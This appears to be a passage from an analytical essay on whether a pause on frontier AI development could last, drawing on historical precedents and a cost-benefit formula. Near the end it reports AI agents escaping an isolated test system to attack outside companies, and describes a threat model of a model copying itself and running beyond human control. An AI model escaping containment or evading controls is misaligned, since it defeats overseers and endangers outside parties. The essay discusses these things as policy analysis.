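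### Whether a pause would cost skills

AI developers would probably forget less during a pause than aircraft makers or reactor builders. They can store code and weights exactly, and their staff would still practise many of the same skills by running and repairing existing models. Lockheed lost an estimated 39 percent of its accumulated experience each year, partly because experienced workers left.

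Some knowledge would still disappear. Fairly few researchers can advance the frontier, and they learn a lot from large training runs that fail. If they spent ten years in other fields, a company might have its old files but few people who knew why the files worked. This loss matters much more for a restriction lasting decades than for one lasting a year or two.

Chips could also keep improving during the pause, because companies would still buy them to run existing models. If better and more plentiful chips account for half of AI's progress and keep coming at their usual pace, a five-year pause would leave 2.5 years of overhang for developers to use when it ended. AI Impacts found no good example of such a catch-up in other technologies.

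### Four views of whether restraint could last

Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint has worked, but he isn't optimistic about AI. In a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, he lists features that helped in earlier cases: a long and uncertain development path with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology. He found these absent or weaker for AI.

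Two of his three points are stronger now. Companies sell each new model while working on the next, and several compete at the frontier. Nuclear-powered aircraft had neither advantage, which made them much easier for Kennedy to cancel. The third point is weaker, because many Americans now dislike AI, though they also use it.

Heninger is more hopeful, arguing that governments could hold back AI for decades with ordinary regulation while the rest of society carried on, as it did when American nuclear construction stopped. He doesn't think this would require a worldwide police state, because the United States can enforce its laws on researchers who live there, and only a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain.

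The concentration of chip making supports Heninger's argument, but nuclear power is a poor match for AI in other ways. American utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly because demand had slowed and money had run short, whereas AI companies have customers, investors and a government that wants them to win. Heninger's evidence is more persuasive that a long restriction is possible than that one is likely.

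Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues the opposite. In the 1810s, British textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their jobs. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites in an industry that employed up to a million people. Far more people gained from cheap cloth than lost their livelihoods, and the article predicts something similar when AI lowers legal fees.

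GM crops in Europe count against this argument, because they offered savings but voters and supermarkets kept them out of most fields. However, GM ingredients saved shoppers very little, and AI may save its users much more. Transformer also acknowledges that the workers now at risk include lawyers, writers and other professionals with far more political influence than the Luddites had. The comparison with the Luddites leaves out people who fear a catastrophe, some of whom run AI companies, and benefits such as cheaper legal advice don't address that fear.

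Fisher and Severini (2025) question the assumption that AI must transform society in *Making AI Inevitable*. They trace such predictions back to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and in 1909 expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have also extrapolated wrongly. One fitted a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people, but it has since reached around 92 percent in the United States.

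Believing that powerful AI is inevitable can also help make it so. If a government is certain that its rival will build powerful AI, it sets *r* close to one and sees little point in waiting. The rival may then speed up in response. Fisher and Severini are right that this certainty depends on a view of history that people can reasonably dispute. But companies don't need to believe that AI is inevitable to build it, because customers and investors already give them enough reason. If progress slows because new ideas become harder to find, as some economists expect, the result would be a stall that governments did not cause.

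### Where AI has no precedent

None of the earlier technologies could do much of the research needed to improve itself. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. In one test described by Fist and Khan, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

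It isn't clear how much this has sped up the field. METR's figures show the length of software tasks that models can complete doubling roughly every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's broader index showed no recent acceleration. Hammond calculated that if the pace of releases kept rising on its recent trend, companies would be producing a new frontier model about once a day by January 2027. They were still far from that pace in November. Shortages of chips or data could keep the pace well below what he expects.

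If AI research did become ten times faster, a company that paused for six weeks would lose sixty weeks of progress at today's pace. This would make *L* much larger and restraint harder. It would also leave governments less time to respond. Congress took about seventeen months to pass an oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez spill. At ten times the speed, AI would advance as much in that time as it now would in about fourteen years.

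A training limit might also stop working once models can do AI research. People can then use them to find better algorithms without training anything large, and interviewing human researchers would no longer reveal who was doing the work. This is why Barnett wants the limit to apply before such models exist. If companies build them first, governments will have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it.

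A restricted AI system might also evade controls by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test system and attacked outside companies. Whales and reactors could not evade controls this way or help their owners avoid inspections. Barnett fears that if a dangerous model could copy itself between computers and keep running without people, even measures as drastic as shutting down the internet might not stop it.

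A single AI failure could also do unusually widespread harm. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that prevents most construction also prevents most of the risk. But AI Impacts warns that one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a restriction as successful as the one on whaling, which a few holdouts continue on a small scale, could still leave the world in danger.

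The danger could also fall on the people who create it, which changes the calculation for a company deciding whether to go ahead. If going ahead raises the chance of a catastrophe by *v*, and the catastrophe would cost the company and its staff *K*, then going ahead pays when

*G* × *T* + *L* > *p* × *C* + *v* × *K*

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the last term is now large enough that frontier researchers should stop even if others continue. Many of those researchers apparently disagree, or think their work makes little difference to *v*. Thomas still works at Anthropic, though he puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent.
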